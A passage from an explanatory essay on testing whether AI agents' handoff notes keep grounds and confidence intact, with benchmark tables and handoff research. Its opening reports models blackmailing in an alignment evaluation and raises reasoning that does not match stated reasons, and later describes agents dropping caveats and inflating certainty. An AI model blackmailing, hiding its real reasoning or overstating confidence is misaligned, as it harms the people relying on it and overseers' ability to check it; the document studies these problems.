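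Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. With much more of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on a very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

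By analogy, training an agent on explanations of why "single sensor, not inspected" belongs in a note might work better than training it on thousands of correctly completed templates. Examples in which the agent advises a technician on what to tell the next shift might also help. Nobody has tested this. Leaving out a caveat also differs from blackmail, because a model may know that blackmail is wrong, while an agent that drops a caveat may have judged it unimportant.

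Training on cases that resemble the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the evaluation and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Similarly, an agent trained on the plant's template could fill in every field and still leave out the grounds and confidence for its claims when it writes a chat message.

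*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how Anthropic's training will shape the alignment of future models. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check whether the reasons in a note are the ones that led to the diagnosis. Rewarding an agent for convincing reasons could then produce a well-written inference field that has little to do with how the agent reached 0.70.

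A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values. The same handoff examples could therefore teach one supplier's model to report doubt in general and another's to report it only about pumps.

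## Testing whether grounds and confidence survive

A plant can find out what its agents have learned by sending claims with known grounds through the chain and comparing what comes out with what went in. Past alarms make good material, because fitters have already established which diagnoses were right. The test could run like this:

1. Give each claim a source, a confidence and a verification status. Keep the correct values in a file that no agent in the chain can open.
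2. Include some well-checked claims. Otherwise a chain that labelled everything "unverified" would pass.
3. Change the names of the equipment, so that no agent can recover a lost detail from the maintenance log.
4. Put the claims into a copy of the system at the point where the diagnosing agent hands over, mixed with about a dozen ordinary items. In a copy, nobody will swap a real pump by mistake.
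5. Run the whole chain, including any compaction, and save every note.
6. Compare each note with the original values.
7. Give the final receiver the last note and nothing else. Ask what it would do, how probable each explanation is and what somebody has already checked.

The final receiver can be an agent or a group of operators. A formula like the one Bishop and colleagues used can estimate how useful a report would be, but not what a reader will do with it.

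### Why the notes and the receiver need separate scores

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, built 100 sets of web pages about invented facts, such as the founding year of a fictional town. Every page in a set gave the same answer, but all of them depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. A model read the pages, labelled the evidence and wrote a briefing. The same model then answered the question without the pages, once from the briefing alone and once from the briefing plus its own label. The results for four older models, out of 100 sets, were:

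| Model | Labelled the evidence as weak | Called the claim established, from the briefing | Called it established, from briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o gave the same number of overconfident answers from the briefing, so a test that scored only the final answers would rate them equally. In 97 cases, however, GPT-4o had judged the evidence correctly but did not convey that judgement in its prose. Attaching the label nearly solved this problem. GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged almost half the sets, an error that no handoff format can fix.

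Damage to a note can also go unnoticed when the final answer is good. Shi and colleagues distinguish a receiver that inherits the sender's doubt from one that makes its own estimate of the risk. An experienced operator who reads "pump bearing worn" might put the probability that it is true at 0.70 because about seven in ten such notes have proved right. Her estimate would match the sender's even though the note conveyed none of the sender's doubt.

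### Four measures

*From Agent Traces to Trust* lists many benchmarks for AI agents, but none that evaluates provenance completely. A plant will have to combine several measures:

| Measure | What the tester looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of fields | Planted values that reach the last note unchanged | Whether the receiver uses them, and whether they were right to begin with |
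| Support by the cited source | Statements that match the record they cite | Missing caveats, and records that share one origin |
| Calibration of the receiver | How often claims it rates at 0.70 prove true | Whether the note influenced the rating |
| Paired test | A change in behaviour when only the grounds change | Whether the change is the right size |

The tester measures survival by comparing the last note with the first record. Stage-by-stage scores like those of Cao and Dou miss damage from earlier stages. A field can also be wrong even if it survives. When Jiao and colleagues took the labels from a weaker model, receivers called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong and in none of the 236 where it was right. The receivers couldn't see the original pages, so they couldn't notice the mistake.

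*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines when a source supports a statement. Roughly, the statement is supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the source. The definition starts with statements that stand alone and extends to those that depend on context, such as "it is worn", where the grader first has to work out what "it" refers to.

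By this standard, "bearing worn" fails if the cited record gives wear a probability of only 0.70. "The sensor read 9 at 21:10" passes, even if the note omits that nobody has inspected the sensor. Three statements about the bearing could also each match a different log entry, even if all three entries come from the same reading. Jiao and colleagues point out the same gap in scores for web citations.

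As in training, a receiver can look well calibrated without reading the notes, so the tester should also check whether the receiver gives higher confidence to the claims that turn out to be true.

### Changing only the grounds

In a paired test, the receiver gets two versions of a note that differ only in the grounds for a claim. For example, both might give the diagnosing agent's 0.70 probability of a worn bearing, based on the 21:10 reading. The first adds "no second reading", and the second adds "portable meter also read 9 at 21:20, which rules out a sensor fault". A receiver that uses the grounds should ask for a meter reading only after the first version. It should keep the probability at 0.70 after the first and raise it to 0.875 after the second.

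Jiao and colleagues paired 96 of their weak sets with strong ones, in which at least two independent original records supported the same claim. Their score is

D = share of strong sets accepted − share of weak sets accepted

where accepting a set means presenting its claim as established. A receiver that trusts everything scores 0, and so does one that trusts nothing. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.03 because it accepted nearly every set of both kinds. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 92% of the strong sets and none of the weak ones, for a score of 0.92.

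However, the text of the weak source often gave its weakness away. In a stricter experiment with 100 new pairs, every page had the same neutral wording, and the two versions differed only in two links that showed which page relied on which:

| Model | Accepted with one shared origin | Accepted with two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
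| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.98 on the first test, higher than Opus, but it hardly reacted when only the links changed. Its high score on that test depended on how the weak source was worded, so the two versions of a plant's note should match in tone and length.

A receiver that takes the same action in both cases may still have considered the grounds. The night operator would swap without a decisive check only if her probability were above 0.95, so she would order the check at both 0.70 and 0.875. This is a reason to ask the receiver for a probability as well as an action. The tester should also run each version several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same note.

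### How many claims to plant

Suppose that all 300 planted claims keep their verification status. If the true loss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The plant can therefore be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%. When no losses are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims, so it is about 10% for 30 claims and about 0.1% for 3,000. One loss among the 300 claims would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

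The limit holds only for cases like those in the test. If 60 of the 300 claims involved an uninspected sensor, the limit for losing that caveat is about 5%. Claims passed on together also provide less evidence. If each note contains ten claims and one bad summary can omit the grounds for all ten, 300 claims may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

The same caution applies to the best result in *LaunderBench*. When the receivers got correct labels, four models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 strong ones. Because all four models worked from the same 100 weak sets, 3% is a safer upper limit on the rate of accepting weak claims than the 0.75% that 400 independent trials would give.

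Testing calibration also takes large samples. Even if a receiver's confidence of 0.70 is exactly right, the share of true claims in a sample of 100 will fall between about 61% and 79% in most tests. A sample of that size can't show whether the receiver should have said 0.75.

### Who should grade the notes

Wherever the note has fields, software should compare numbers, times, identifiers and status values exactly. It can't easily tell whether "we think the bearing has gone" preserves the doubt in "bearing probably worn", so the plant needs human raters or a language model to judge free text. Hesitant wording can bias a model judge.

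*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges of answers to factual questions, giving them the correct answers for reference. The researchers added firm or hesitant phrases to the answers being judged without changing the facts. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain form, but only 73.7% when they included phrases such as "I'm not sure". For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on the hesitant versions. Human raters were right about 87% of the time with or without the added phrases.

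Some hesitant answers began with "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could reasonably treat as a refusal. But the bias also appeared when judges compared two answers. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hesitant phrases to GPT-4o's answers.

A judge biased against hedges might prefer "pump bearing worn" to "bearing probably worn" and so reward the dropped hedge that the test is meant to detect. The five models tested are old, and the larger ones were generally less biased. A plant can check its own judge with pairs of notes that differ only in a hedge.

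Asking the judge a narrow question makes its labels more reliable. In *LaunderBench*, the main score depended only on whether an answer presented the claim as established. Two stronger models agreed with the judge on about 98% of 2,072 answers, and a blind audit by human raters found perfect agreement on this distinction. Raters agreed less on finer labels, as did the raters who judged degrees of certainty in the study by Belem and colleagues.

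Human raters are better at judging the impression a whole note gives and at checking a sample of the model judge's decisions, but they are slow. In *LaunderBench*, the median rater took about 2.7 hours to grade 112 answers. At that rate, 300 answers would take about seven hours.

Grading errors can outnumber the losses the test is meant to measure. A judge that wrongly reports a loss in 2% of intact notes will report about six false losses in 300 intact notes, so a person should check every reported loss. The tester can estimate how many losses the judge misses by adding some deliberately damaged notes to the batch.

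### Finding where the error began

With planted claims, the tester can compare the saved notes in order and see where a field disappeared. A real job has no list of correct values, so when one goes wrong, somebody has to work out what happened from the log.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The task is to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

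Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report higher scores for newer models. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29:

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
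| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages imply that the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the differences between these models mean little. Newer models may do better. But a method that picks the wrong step about half the time, even in short logs, is useful mainly for suggesting where a person should look first.

Small programs trained on labelled failures can locate errors better than a prompted large model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, which a small network then scores for signs of error. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also takes account of each agent's role and its other steps. On a different set of failures, ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 75.2% and 52.7% for StepFinder and 54.3% and 32.7% for a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro.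 A plant that runs the planted-claim test also gets labelled failures for training.

The tester can check a suspected cause by experiment. If the summarising agent dropped "not inspected", the tester can restore it, rerun the rest of the chain several times and see whether the receiver now asks for a meter reading. Fixing a later step is sometimes better than fixing the earliest error. A scheduling agent that asked about the sensor before ordering a swap would also have prevented the mistake, and might catch others like it.

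*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the test environment before blaming an agent. In the pump test, a clock that was wrong by an hour could make a correctly copied "21:10" look like an error. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the verdict should be "unresolved".

### Assessing handoffs between people

Hospitals have faced a similar measurement problem for longer. One approach is to question both the sender and the receiver, as in the Chicago study of first-year doctors. In *Measuring Agreement After CICU Handoffs*, both answered the same questions about each patient in a children's cardiac intensive care unit. Across 90 handoffs, average agreement ranged from 41% to 87%, depending on the question. Agreement on active heart problems was 87% for patients taking the fewest drugs and 55% for those taking the most. But two people who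 agree on a wrong answer score as well as two who agree on the right one. A planted claim avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answer.

Another approach is to have an observer assess handoffs with a checklist. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* describes a checklist of 20 items, including vital signs, medication and abnormal findings. Information that contradicted the record counted as an error, and missing information counted as an omission. Two nurses made independent random checks twice a week. An observer with the record can catch both errors and omissions, but can't see what the receiver understood.

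Staff can also rate handoffs. The Handover Evaluation Scale has 13 items: six on the quality of information, four on interaction and support, and three on efficiency. In *Correlation between the quality of nursing handover, job satisfaction, and group cohesion*, a study of psychiatric nurses, the scale had an internal consistency of 0.96 out of 1. This means that nurses who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, but the information handed over could still have been wrong. Senders' ratings can be too high, as in Chicago, and Riesenberg (2012), in *Shift-to-Shift Handoff Research*, warns that senders may overrate their handoffs more when they know the listener well.

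None of these methods has become a general measure of handoff quality. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, attribute this to the different purposes a handoff serves. They identified seven from about 400 articles, including passing on information, transferring responsibility and exposing mistaken assumptions. A receiver who challenges a wrong diagnosis serves the last purpose but lowers the agreement score. Even within emergency care, *Handover of Critical Patients in Urgent Care and Emergency Settings* found only three validated tools, all with shortcomings.

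The planted-claim test also covers only some of these purposes. It measures whether information and doubt reach the receiver, but not whether somebody accepted responsibility for the pump, so a plant needs a separate check for that.

### Monitoring daily use

Test results go out of date when a supplier updates a model or the plant adds an agent, so staff should repeat the test after each change. Between tests, they can compare a random sample of real notes with the original records. Ten notes a week would give 300 in about seven months. The sample should include jobs that ended well, because the same errors in a note could cause harm next time.

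Later outcomes are the best check on confidence. A plant can record them in the table it uses to correct an agent's confidence figures, with separate entries for each model version. At one confirmed diagnosis a day, the first 100 results take more than three months to collect, so the table will be slow to reveal a problem.

The clearest sign of trouble that software can look for straight away is confidence that rises with no new evidence. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves for a simplified chain that imperfect relaying can only weaken a signal. If each step preserves a share γ of the signal, the share left after *L* steps is γ raised to the power *L*. Suppose the probability of a worn bearing is 0.70 in the diagnosing agent's output and 0.85 in the shift's note. The software should look for a new reading or a logged check that explains the rise, and alert someone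 if it finds none.

Wording can become firmer even when the numbers stay the same, which Ghafouri and Ferrara call "certainty inflation". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports this effect in agents' stored memories, where the recording step turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated statements. In all five models tested, a single wrong memory then affected the whole chain of later steps. Auditors should therefore compare both notes and log entries with the original messages.

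A drop in the number of meter readings operators take is harder to interpret. The agent's diagnoses may have become more reliable, or the agent may have stopped recording in its notes that the sensor is unchecked. An auditor can find out which by comparing recent notes with the records they are based on.
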